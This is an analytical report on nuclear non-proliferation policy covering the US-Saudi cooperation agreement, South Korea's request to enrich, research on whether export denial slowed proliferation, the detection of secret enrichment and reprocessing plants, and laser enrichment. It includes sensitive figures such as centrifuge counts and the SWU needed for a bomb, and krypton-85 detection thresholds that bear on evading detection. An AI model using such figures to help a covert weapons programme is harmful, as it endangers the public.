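| Consultation with other suppliers | Due before any transfer begins |

On this evidence the United States has not yet broken the guidelines, because they apply when a supplier authorises a transfer. It would break them if it supplied an enrichment plant while Saudi Arabia still lacked proper export controls. It could try to defend the lack of an Additional Protocol by arguing that the bilateral agreement is a suitable safeguards agreement with the IAEA. But the guidelines accept such agreements only "pending" a protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not promised to adopt one.

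### The case for it

The administration presents the agreement mainly as a commercial and strategic gain. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says the multi-billion-dollar partnership will bring American jobs and exports, and that the agreement's terms meet the highest standards of non-proliferation. Supporters add that if the United States stayed out, Russia or China would take the business and ask for fewer assurances.

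That argument is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Russia and China would like to sell Saudi Arabia reactors, but Menton finds that neither has shown much interest in giving customers enrichment technology. Rosatom prefers to sell a reactor with a lifetime supply of fuel, and a Saudi enrichment plant would compete with those fuel sales.

Richard Nephew, a former US official who worked on the negotiations with Iran, defends the deal more carefully. He had criticised the terms reported in the press but found the actual text much better (Nephew 2026, *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*). The joint study must consider the risk of proliferation and American interests as well as cost. The ban on transferring secret data would make it illegal for Americans to tell the Saudis how the centrifuges work. The United States would also be involved closely enough in the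 Saudi programme to have something like a veto over it. Nephew still worries about cheating and the precedent.

The study may well find no reason to build a plant. Wright himself has said there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia, since "They don't even have a nuclear reactor yet." That makes it hard to see why the United States needed to offer a path to enrichment now.

Robert Einhorn, a former senior State Department official, conditionally supports the agreement. He thinks it could revive the American nuclear industry and keep Russia and China from playing an important role in Saudi Arabia, but could also increase the risk of proliferation without adequate limits on enrichment, according to ZNetwork's *A Deal Without Safeguards*. In October he developed this position in Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026). Congress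 can act on such a view by approving an agreement and attaching conditions to later exports, as it did with China.

### The case against it

The critics object mainly to the missing protocol and the path to enrichment. In the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), they point out that the United States has never given enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. They doubt that a black-box plant would keep the technology secret from Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials could learn about it during the joint study, and the Saudi nuclear regulator might need technical details to license the plant. If relations collapsed, Saudi Arabia could nationalise the plant.

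Seizure seems a more serious danger than leaks, because a seized plant could enrich uranium immediately, while a few leaked details would not give Saudi Arabia a centrifuge industry. The United States could reduce the danger by insisting on a way to disable the machines remotely, or by keeping only a small stock of uranium at the site, but the public text leaves these arrangements for later.

Two confidential letters accompany the agreement. According to press reports, if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium on its own or with another supplier after ten years. The bilateral inspections might not cover a plant built without the United States. If the reports are right, the American veto that Nephew values would be temporary.

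Critics also expect other countries to ask for the same terms, as the UAE could under its revision clause. President Trump has proposed that Iran stop enriching for 15 or 20 years. That will be harder to demand while Saudi Arabia prepares to start enriching, because Iran has long refused restrictions that do not apply to other countries without nuclear weapons.

### The vote in Congress

The agreement takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution to block it. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents would in practice need two-thirds of both chambers. Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey, introduced such a resolution on 15 October, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026).

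On 1 December, US senators expected the Senate to vote within days on a resolution to block the Saudi nuclear agreement, but the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, according to Zengerle (2026), *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. Two days later, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to come into force later that month. The Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and the new Congress could still make the agreement difficult to carry out.

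The day after announcing the agreement, Trump said it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition, and Saudi Arabia has not publicly accepted it.

### South Korea asks for the same

South Korea has a better commercial case for enrichment than Saudi Arabia. It has more than twenty power reactors and sells reactors abroad, but it imports all its enriched uranium. South Korean governments have long complained that the United States treats Japan more generously. Japan enriches uranium, and its agreement with the United States gives advance consent for reprocessing. South Korea's agreement allows enrichment below 20 percent only if a joint high-level commission approves.

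The United States opposed using that option until November 2025, when Trump reversed the policy. The two governments are now negotiating the size and terms of a South Korean enrichment programme, which will not use American technology. South Korea has an Additional Protocol and belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it would be hard to justify denying South Korea what Saudi Arabia might receive without an Additional Protocol.

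The main argument for caution is that South Korea faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, and polls regularly find that most South Koreans want their own nuclear weapons. In 1992 the two Koreas promised each other not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke that promise long ago, which makes it hard to ask the South to keep it.

If South Korea builds its own centrifuges, the supplier guidelines will hardly affect the plant, because no other country will be selling South Korea the technology. The United States will still have influence through its rights over the nuclear material it supplies and through the military alliance, which it used in the 1970s to stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant.

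## Did withholding the technology slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than governments expected in the 1960s. Defenders of export restraint give part of the credit to suppliers that refused to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. The evidence supports a modest version of this claim. Help with enrichment or reprocessing probably made the few states that were trying to build a bomb more likely to succeed, but most countries never tried.

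In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. A secret study by his defence secretary had named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. Half of them eventually did. After India's test in 1974 the CIA listed ten more candidates, but since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its own. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, tells this history in Asterisk magazine. Suppliers began to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology at about the time the spread slowed, but other things were also discouraging proliferation.

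### Help with the sensitive steps

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, compared countries year by year from 1945 to 2000. He recorded whether each had ever received "sensitive nuclear assistance", meaning help to design and build a nuclear weapon, help to build enrichment or reprocessing plants, or a significant amount of weapons-grade material. Twelve countries had received it. He then estimated how much this assistance changed a country's risk of acquiring the bomb, adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade.

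Sensitive assistance multiplied the risk by about eight, and by about four among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes. When Kroenig compared recipients only with similar countries that had received no such help, the figure was about thirteen.

These numbers depend on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance first. Kroenig found that the effect remained statistically significant if he left out any one of the three, but not if he left out two. The other nine recipients had no bomb by 2000. They include Japan, which received French help with reprocessing from 1971. Some of the classifications are debatable. Kroenig describes Egypt as a country that failed because nobody would help it, yet he lists it as receiving reprocessing help from France in 1980.

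A country's industrial capacity mattered more than foreign help. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about thirty times the risk of proliferation of one below that threshold. Suppliers of nuclear equipment can do very little about a country's industrial capacity.

The individual histories are more persuasive than the multiplier. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. Israel had assembled a bomb by 1967. The Soviet Union supplied China with key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Both countries would very likely have taken longer alone.

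### Help of every other kind

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

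If he is right, the sensitive steps are harder to separate from the rest of the fuel cycle than the suppliers assumed. A country that buys only a reactor also gains trained engineers who may later build the enrichment or reprocessing plant that nobody would sell it. India did something similar when it reprocessed fuel from its Canadian reactor in its own plant.

Kroenig, by contrast, found that countries that had received foreign help building research or power reactors were less likely to acquire the bomb, although the result was statistically significant only in some versions of his model. He suggests that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries give up weapons in return for civilian help, may be working.

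Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they counted different things. Kroenig looked at whether a country had received help to build a reactor, while Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which led to no reactor. Miller (2017) reports in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. An agreement may also result from interest in a bomb rather than cause it, since a government that wants to keep the option open has good reason to sign several.

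Miller tested the effect of power programmes directly. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 percent a year, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. This is weak support for Fuhrmann, because the higher rate represents only four weapons programmes. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40 percent higher in countries with power programmes, but he could not distinguish that difference from chance. With so few cases, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

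The order of events also counts against the idea that nuclear power simply leads to nuclear weapons. Ten countries had a power programme at some point while they were pursuing weapons, but in five of them the weapons programme came first. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

Even so, Fuhrmann is right that the boundary between civilian and sensitive aid is unclear. Hot cells are shielded rooms where workers handle radioactive material by remote control, and Kroenig counts them as components of a reprocessing plant. The United States exported hot cells to Iran as civilian aid before the 1979 revolution. It also supplied a research reactor, and between 1988 and 1992 Iran used fuel pellets irradiated in that reactor for secret reprocessing experiments.

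Fuhrmann still thinks suppliers should require their customers to forgo enrichment and reprocessing plants, as he recommended in a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations. His findings are a reason to expect less from that policy, because a customer that keeps its promise for twenty years will by then have people with the skills to build those plants.

### Can a country build centrifuges by itself?

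Refusing to sell enrichment plants achieves little if the buyers can build their own. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, examined centrifuge development in twenty countries in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He concluded that nearly any state could now make the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could block.

Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by Kemp's count, fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very limited technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. Kemp accepts that access to technology was once a constraint but thinks it stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. The centrifuge has stayed the same while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere. He therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why countries want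 nuclear weapons.

Iraq is an awkward case for the argument that withholding the technology made little difference. Between 1981 and 1991 it tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, chemical methods and lasers before settling on electromagnetic separation, a method from the 1940s. It spent billions of dollars and never made a bomb. A centrifuge rotor has to spin at around 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep it from crashing. They learn much of this skill through practice rather than from drawings. When China helped Pakistan with enrichment in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

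A country that can build one working centrifuge also still has to build enough of them for an enrichment plant. With machines like Iran's first generation, it would have to keep more than 5,000 running for a year to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium.

Countries rarely do all this alone, as Kroenig and David Albright, a specialist on nuclear smuggling, have both stressed, according to Carnegie's *Parsing Hype* (2010), but that doesn't show that they need help. A government in a hurry will buy whatever it can, including things it could eventually have made. In Miller's account, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme.

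North Korea offers better evidence that a poor country can manage one of the sensitive steps. It began building a plutonium-producing reactor in about 1980 and followed it with a reprocessing plant. By 1992 the IAEA had concluded that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Kroenig dates the first sensitive assistance it received to 1997. But North Korea did have scientists trained in the Soviet Union, the sort of help that worries Fuhrmann.

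Kemp may therefore be right about what a patient state could do, but understate how much suppliers' refusals hinder a state in a hurry. The lack of outside help seems to have delayed several programmes by years, and it would have stopped some governments that were unwilling to wait that long.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained Urenco's centrifuge designs while working for one of its contractors in the Netherlands in the early 1970s.

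Even with the stolen designs and help from China, Pakistan took about eighteen years to build a nuclear weapon. It began its weapons programme in early 1972, received enrichment technology, highly enriched uranium and a weapon design from China in the 1980s, and is believed to have assembled its first weapon in 1990.

Pakistan then became a supplier itself, passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002 with Khan's help. Kroenig treats these transfers as state assistance because heads of state and army chiefs supported them, although people often describe the Khan network as a private smuggling business.

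The governments that owned Urenco could guard their plants more carefully after the theft, but they could not get the designs back. Pakistan belonged to neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the suppliers' promises to one another did not bind it. That one theft in the 1970s was still helping new enrichment programmes about 25 years later.

Pakistan's customers made less progress than one might expect. Libya gave up its nuclear programme without building a bomb. Iran still had no bomb in 2007, when US intelligence thought it might be able to produce one by 2009 at the earliest. North Korea tested a device in 2006, but it had been making plutonium since before the Pakistani deals. A country with leaked designs doesn't have to invent the machine, but it still has to find the parts, build thousands of copies and learn to run them. Once its engineers have done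 that, suppliers have nothing left to withhold.

### Other reasons for the slow spread

Lack of interest probably did more than any export rule to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Robichaud argues that the great majority of countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against it. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes but had never pursued weapons as of 2009. Several of them, including Finland, Japan and both Germanys, were in dangerous regions. About thirty countries have at some point had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, more than three times as many as have the bomb today, and suppliers' refusals cannot explain why the others do not have it.

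Some countries also lost interest in nuclear weapons too early for the suppliers' restrictions to be the cause. Sweden, Canada and Australia all considered acquiring them, but all three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1973, before the London talks began.

Kroenig disagrees about the importance of demand. He found only modest support for explanations based on what countries want, and thinks scholars should study what countries are able to build. But he measured demand by things like rivalries, alliances and trade, which are crude indicators of whether a country's leaders wanted a bomb.

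Alliances gave some countries less reason to want nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies that did without them, and the Soviet Union kept its own allies from building them. In Kroenig's main model, countries with a nuclear-armed ally had about a sixth of the risk of acquiring the bomb compared with other countries, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo Roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance* (van Hooft, 2020) summarises Lanoszka's more sceptical view. Lanoszka argues that an alliance may not stop a country from seeking weapons, and that American coercion has mattered less than people assume. In his account, an ally's economic or technological dependence on its protector works better.

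The treaty's own effect is hard to isolate. Kroenig found that its members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but countries that did not want them had the least reason to stay out. The treaty was also weak at first, and several countries with active weapons programmes did not sign it in those years. It probably mattered more later, once nearly every country had joined and a government that wanted a bomb had to break its treaty commitment to get one.

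Miller puts more weight on sanctions. A country with a nuclear power industry has more to lose if other countries catch it working on a bomb, because they can cut off its fuel and equipment. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Foreign companies and inspectors also give intelligence agencies more to look at, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to notice.

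This explanation is partly compatible with denial, because a threat to cut off fuel works best on a country that cannot make its own. Suppliers kept their customers dependent by refusing to sell enrichment plants, which made later threats of sanctions more credible. This account also fits Kroenig's finding that countries with foreign-built reactors were, if anything, less likely to build the bomb.

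### How much credit does denial deserve?

According to Miller's list, seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons from 1954 onward, and seven succeeded. The other ten were Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan. Withholding the technology stopped at most these ten, plus any countries that never started because they knew nobody would sell them enrichment or reprocessing plants. The second group is impossible to count, but many countries had such plants and built no bomb, which suggests that the group is small.

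Most of the ten also had other reasons to stop. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, which the United States could use as leverage when it wanted France to cancel their reprocessing plants. The refusals mattered in those two cases because a country with a stock of separated plutonium would have been much harder to persuade to give up a weapons programme. Losing its French plant only delayed Pakistan and led it to take a different route to the bomb.

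Delay is still valuable, because a government may fall, make peace with its neighbours or decide that the programme costs too much before it has built a weapon. Denial probably slowed several determined states and preserved the dependence that made sanctions frightening. It explains much less about why well over a hundred other countries have no nuclear weapons.

The restraints that did more than export controls to slow the spread of nuclear weapons may now be weakening. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a study by the Washington think tanks CNAS and CSIS, predicts that sanctions will become less effective as countries find ways around them and American financial dominance declines. Harvard's Belfer Center points to allies' growing uncertainty about American security commitments. Kemp's doubts about export controls will matter much more if more governments start to want a bomb, because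 the controls will then have to hold back industrial countries far better equipped than Pakistan was in the 1970s.

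## Can a hidden enrichment or reprocessing plant be found?

Governments have uncovered several secret nuclear plants, but usually years after the work began, and often because a person or a document revealed them. No instrument can search a whole country for a centrifuge plant. This seriously weakens a system that withholds only two steps. Suppliers can refuse to sell centrifuges, and inspectors can account for all the uranium at declared sites, but neither measure affects a plant that nobody knows about.

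If other governments find a hidden plant during construction, they have time for talks, sanctions or an attack, but they may be too late if it has already run for a year.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) divides detection into two steps, finding evidence that a secret plant may exist and then confirming or dismissing the suspicion. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, the IAEA has no comprehensive way of its own to find undeclared plants, so it depends heavily on intelligence that governments choose to share. It also has very limited means of resolving a suspicion. The Additional Protocol strengthens the IAEA at both steps.

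### Enrichment plants have become harder to see

The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. The American plant at Oak Ridge, built during the Second World War, covered about 44 acres, and the Eurodif plant in France used most of the output of three large power reactors. Buildings that large, giving off that much heat, are easy to spot in satellite images.

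Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, while a modern centrifuge takes about 50. Producing the 5,400 SWU needed for one bomb would use 13.5 million kilowatt-hours in a diffusion plant. A centrifuge plant would use 270,000, roughly what 25 American homes use in a year. Diffusion plants supplied a quarter of the world's enrichment in 2007 and none in 2017, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry overview. Switching to centrifuges saved the industry a great deal of energy, but centrifuge plants are the hardest kind for outsiders to find.

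The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* compared how well outsiders could detect each kind of plant. Some of the comparison is based on models rather than field tests.

| Plant | Satellite images | Air samples taken nearby | Air samples taken far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reprocessing plant | No | Yes | Large plants only |
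| Gaseous diffusion plant | Yes | Likely | No |
| Electromagnetic separation plant | By its heat | Yes | No |
| Centrifuge plant | No | Unlikely | No |

A country that wants plutonium needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and outsiders could notice either one. Enriching uranium with centrifuges doesn't require a reactor, so outsiders have one fewer facility to notice.

Centrifuge plants occasionally leak uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air to form a fine dust found only around uranium processing. R. Scott Kemp wants to detect this dust with cheap solar-powered sensors placed around a country. He told MIT News' *Explained* in 2018 that the sensors would need to be extremely sensitive and that engineers had not yet developed them. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) had concluded that nobody had deployed a robust system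 for detecting any secret nuclear activity from environmental traces.

### The gas that reprocessing releases

Reprocessing gives off a more useful signal, the radioactive gas krypton-85. Fission in a reactor produces the gas, which stays trapped in the fuel until workers cut the fuel open and dissolve it. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, rain does not wash it out of the air, and its half-life of 10.8 years gives it time to travel.

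*Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) describes how Britain and the United States used krypton-85 in the air to track Soviet plutonium production during the Cold War. British aircraft flew secret missions over the Soviet Union, filled pressure bottles with air and brought them home for analysis. In the 1980s, independent American scientists estimated the Soviet plutonium stockpile from published krypton measurements. They took the total in the atmosphere, subtracted what known American reprocessing had released, and corrected for decay.

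The same method is much less effective at detecting one small plant. Measurements around a German reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe suggest that a monitor 5 kilometres away could detect the separation of 40 grams of plutonium a week. To be detected at 130 kilometres, the plant would have to separate about 1,000 grams a week, or one significant quantity every two months. Local winds make a large difference. At a site 60 kilometres from Japan's Tokai plant, the threshold was 6,300 grams a week, about six times the 130-kilometre figure for Karlsruhe, even though the site was less than half as far away.

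Schoeppner calculated that krypton from North Korea's plant at Yongbyon, reprocessing at its likely rate, would probably not be detectable outside the country. A monitor in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres from the plant, would detect it on about 15 percent of the days when the plant released it. In the 1990s the CIA supplied equipment for the Russian embassy in Pyongyang, apparently to monitor for krypton.

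The main obstacle is the krypton-85 already in the air from seven decades of reprocessing. European air contains about 1.39 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of it per cubic metre, according to *Improved and automated krypton assay for low-background xenon detectors with Auto-RGMS* (2025). Laboratory instruments can measure less than a hundredth of that level, but analysts still have to decide whether a slightly high reading comes from a hidden plant or from a known one upwind. In 2018 Schoeppner judged telling them apart virtually impossible in Europe because of the large French and British plants. Britain has since closed its plants, but France still reprocesses.

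A permanent network of monitors would need stations about 300 kilometres apart, which means hundreds of them for Europe alone. Schoeppner prefers taking air samples at random places. If a plant's detectable plume covers an area A within a search region R, the chance that at least one of n samples lands in the plume is:

P = 1 − (1 − A/R)ⁿ

A plant separating one significant quantity a month has an average plume of about 23,000 square kilometres. In a region of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the United States, each sample has a 0.23 percent chance of landing in the plume. Detecting the plant within the month with 90 percent probability takes about 1,000 samples, or 33 a day. Schoeppner's own estimate is 50 a day where the background fluctuates moderately, and 150 a day for a plant that takes a year to separate the same amount.

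That is expensive but not unreasonable, and it would get cheaper if the known reprocessing plants closed. He estimates that thirty years after the last release, inspectors would need only a tenth as many samples. Countries that reprocess openly under full inspection therefore make secret reprocessing harder to detect. The Additional Protocol allows this kind of wide-area sampling only with the approval of the IAEA's Board, and the agency had never used it as of a 2007 review by the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

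### What a few particles reveal

Once inspectors are inside a building, they have a much more powerful method. They wipe floors, pipes and equipment with small cloths and send them to laboratories. The laboratories pick out single particles of uranium or plutonium, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure their isotopes. In 2007 the agency was taking 800 to 1,000 of these swipe samples a year.

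If an operator says a plant has never enriched uranium above 5 percent and a particle found there is 40 percent uranium-235, the operator has to explain the discrepancy. Laboratories can sometimes also tell when the material was last purified, because its decay products build up at a known rate. Particles travel on shoes and machinery, so a swipe sample from one site can point to work at another.

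In 2003 Iran said it had never enriched uranium, but swipe samples from Natanz and from Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop, but insisted that the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand foreign parts. The IAEA later compared the particles with Pakistani equipment, and the results mostly supported this explanation. The particles had led to the discovery of secret centrifuge tests, but they were not proof that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium.

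A later case was also ambiguous. In January 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Fordow, where Iran had declared 60 percent. Iran blamed brief fluctuations in the cascade, and the agency eventually said its information did not contradict this. Swipe samples are very good at revealing specific discrepancies like this one, but inspectors must already know which building to visit.

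### Pictures, purchases and people

Satellite images can help analysts find that building by showing excavation, new roads, power lines and unusual security, and commercial companies now sell images good enough for private researchers to use. But a picture of a roof or a tunnel entrance seldom proves what is underneath. In 1999 American inspectors visited a large underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea that US intelligence had suspected was nuclear, and found empty tunnels. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes the same difficulty at Natanz and Fordow, where satellite images showed activity after the 2025 bombing but the agency could not confirm its purpose without going there.

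Procurement tracking means watching for orders of special steel, vacuum pumps, high-frequency power supplies and similar goods. It has sometimes worked very well. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya, which renounced its weapons programmes two months later. But many of these goods have other uses. In 2002 the US government argued that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The tubes were for artillery rockets, and inspectors found no revived enrichment programme after the invasion. Even when analysts interpret purchases correctly, they may learn only that a country has a programme, not where the plant is.

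People who know about a hidden plant may also reveal it. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that a leak by someone who knows is the surest way to locate a hidden store of weapons or bomb material. It cites Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who disclosed Israel's programme, and defectors from Iraq and North Korea. A production plant should offer more opportunities for leaks than a store, because it needs more people over a longer time. The council also discussed "societal verification", a proposal for states to pass laws that require citizens to report violations to an international body and protect those who do. This seems least likely to work in the countries that worry inspectors most.

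### Five discoveries

The discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment programme changed the rules for inspections. The programme began in the early 1980s, while the IAEA was regularly inspecting Iraq's declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and finding nothing wrong. It relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which the United States had abandoned soon after the Second World War. This method uses so much power that it should have been one of the easier ones to notice, but few analysts expected anyone to revive it. The programme was found almost a decade after it began, and only because the UN Security Council ordered inspections after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. An Iraqi defector described the equipment, and that June inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) dates the recognition of the limits of checking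 declared sites to this episode.

An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington in August 2002, but called it a fuel factory. Western intelligence agencies may already have known about it. Private analysts then found the site in commercial satellite images and recognised it as a centrifuge plant. Inspectors first visited in February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant, with parts for many more. Iran had started building in 2001 and had not yet put uranium into the centrifuges at Natanz, so in that sense the discovery was early, but Iran had been working on centrifuges for about fifteen years by then.

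Iran could also say that it had not yet been required to declare the plant. Under the rule that applied at the time, it had to send design information only 180 days before uranium arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, which requires notice as soon as a country decides to build. It announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old rule, but the IAEA did not accept this.

Outsiders failed for years to identify a reactor in Syria, although reactors are supposedly the easiest nuclear facilities to find. Construction near the Euphrates began in about 2001. American analysts saw the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was, and it gave off no heat because the reactor had never run. In the spring of 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside, reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that September, when it was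 almost ready to operate. IAEA inspectors visited nine months later and found particles of processed uranium in swipe samples. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. According to Schoeppner, nobody has identified the reprocessing plant that Syria would have needed to extract the plutonium. Either Syria had not built one or it has not been found.

In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the existence of Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Their intelligence agencies had watched it for several years but have never fully explained how they found it. Iran had written to the IAEA a few days before the announcement, apparently after learning that the plant had been discovered. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in 2007, but satellite images suggested that work had resumed there in 2006.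 In October 2009, inspectors found that no centrifuges had been installed, and Iran did not begin enriching there until the end of 2011.

Fordow's size was evidence that it was meant for weapons rather than power. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. At 1 SWU a year each, they would take 35 years to enrich one year's fuel for a large power reactor, but less than two years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium.

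North Korea revealed its enrichment plant itself. In November 2010 it took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, to a building at Yongbyon, where he saw about 2,000 centrifuges. American officials had suspected since 2002 that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium, mainly because of what it was buying. They had reportedly also found traces of highly enriched uranium on documents it handed over in 2008. Yet the plant was on one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, and inspectors had been there until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. Hecker's hosts said the plant could do 8,000 SWU a year. If so, it could produce enough material for a bomb about every eight months.

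In three of these cases, other governments learned of the plant before it had produced any bomb material, a better result than one would expect from the table of signatures. Intelligence agencies can learn of a plant by reading an engineer's email or recruiting a supplier, without detecting its centrifuges from space. Kemp thinks that traditional intelligence has revealed more about Iran's programme than IAEA inspections have. Secrecy often fails, but the record includes only plants that somebody found, so it cannot show how often secrecy succeeds. North Korea's hall suggests that a closed country can get quite far in secret.

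A government considering a secret plant does not know the odds of detection either. It risks sanctions or bombing if anyone reveals the plant, which probably deters some governments even though technical detection methods are poor.

### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June but cancelled when Israel began bombing that morning.

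Iran stopped applying the stricter rule on early notice in February 2021. The IAEA says Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and full-scope safeguards that does not follow the rule. If Iran had followed it, the agency would have received designs for the Isfahan plant when Iran decided to build it and could have checked the construction. Instead, the agency learned of the plant from a declaration one day before the war.

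In February 2026 the agency asked again to see the plant. It offered to begin by examining the design documents in Tehran if a visit was too difficult. Iran replied that the plant had been attacked, but did not say whether it had contained any uranium.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its condition or whether it held nuclear material. The agency said it was "increasingly concerned", according to the same article. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, although one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown.

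The plant may be wrecked, empty or unfinished. But Grossi, the agency's head, said in March that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the same tunnels. Starting with that material, a plant with fewer centrifuges than the inspectors saw at Natanz in 2003 could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year.

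## Would laser enrichment make the step too small to watch?

Lasers could make a secret enrichment plant smaller, but centrifuge plants are already very hard to find, and a laser plant would probably be harder to build than a centrifuge plant. Nobody yet enriches uranium commercially with lasers. The United States has just licensed the first plant meant to do so, in Kentucky, but the company behind it has not yet made a final decision to invest.

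### Picking out one isotope with light

An atom or molecule absorbs only certain colours of light. The three extra neutrons in uranium-238 shift those colours slightly, so a precisely tuned laser can excite uranium-235 and leave uranium-238 almost untouched. The excited uranium then behaves differently, so the plant can separate it.

Engineers have tried two main routes. The atomic route heats uranium metal into a vapour. Lasers give the uranium-235 atoms an electric charge, and an electric field pulls them onto a collector. The molecular route starts with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuge plants use, and lasers excite the molecules that contain uranium-235.

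The US government funded work on both processes. According to the National Academies, it dropped the molecular process, developed at Los Alamos, in the early 1980s and chose the atomic process, developed at Lawrence Livermore, in 1985. Exxon had pursued both privately and withdrew in 1981. The Livermore programme cost about $2 billion and got as far as a full-scale pilot plant. USEC, the company that had taken over the government's enrichment business, stopped backing it in June 1999, when enrichment prices were falling. USEC said the likely returns did not justify the risk and the capital needed, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

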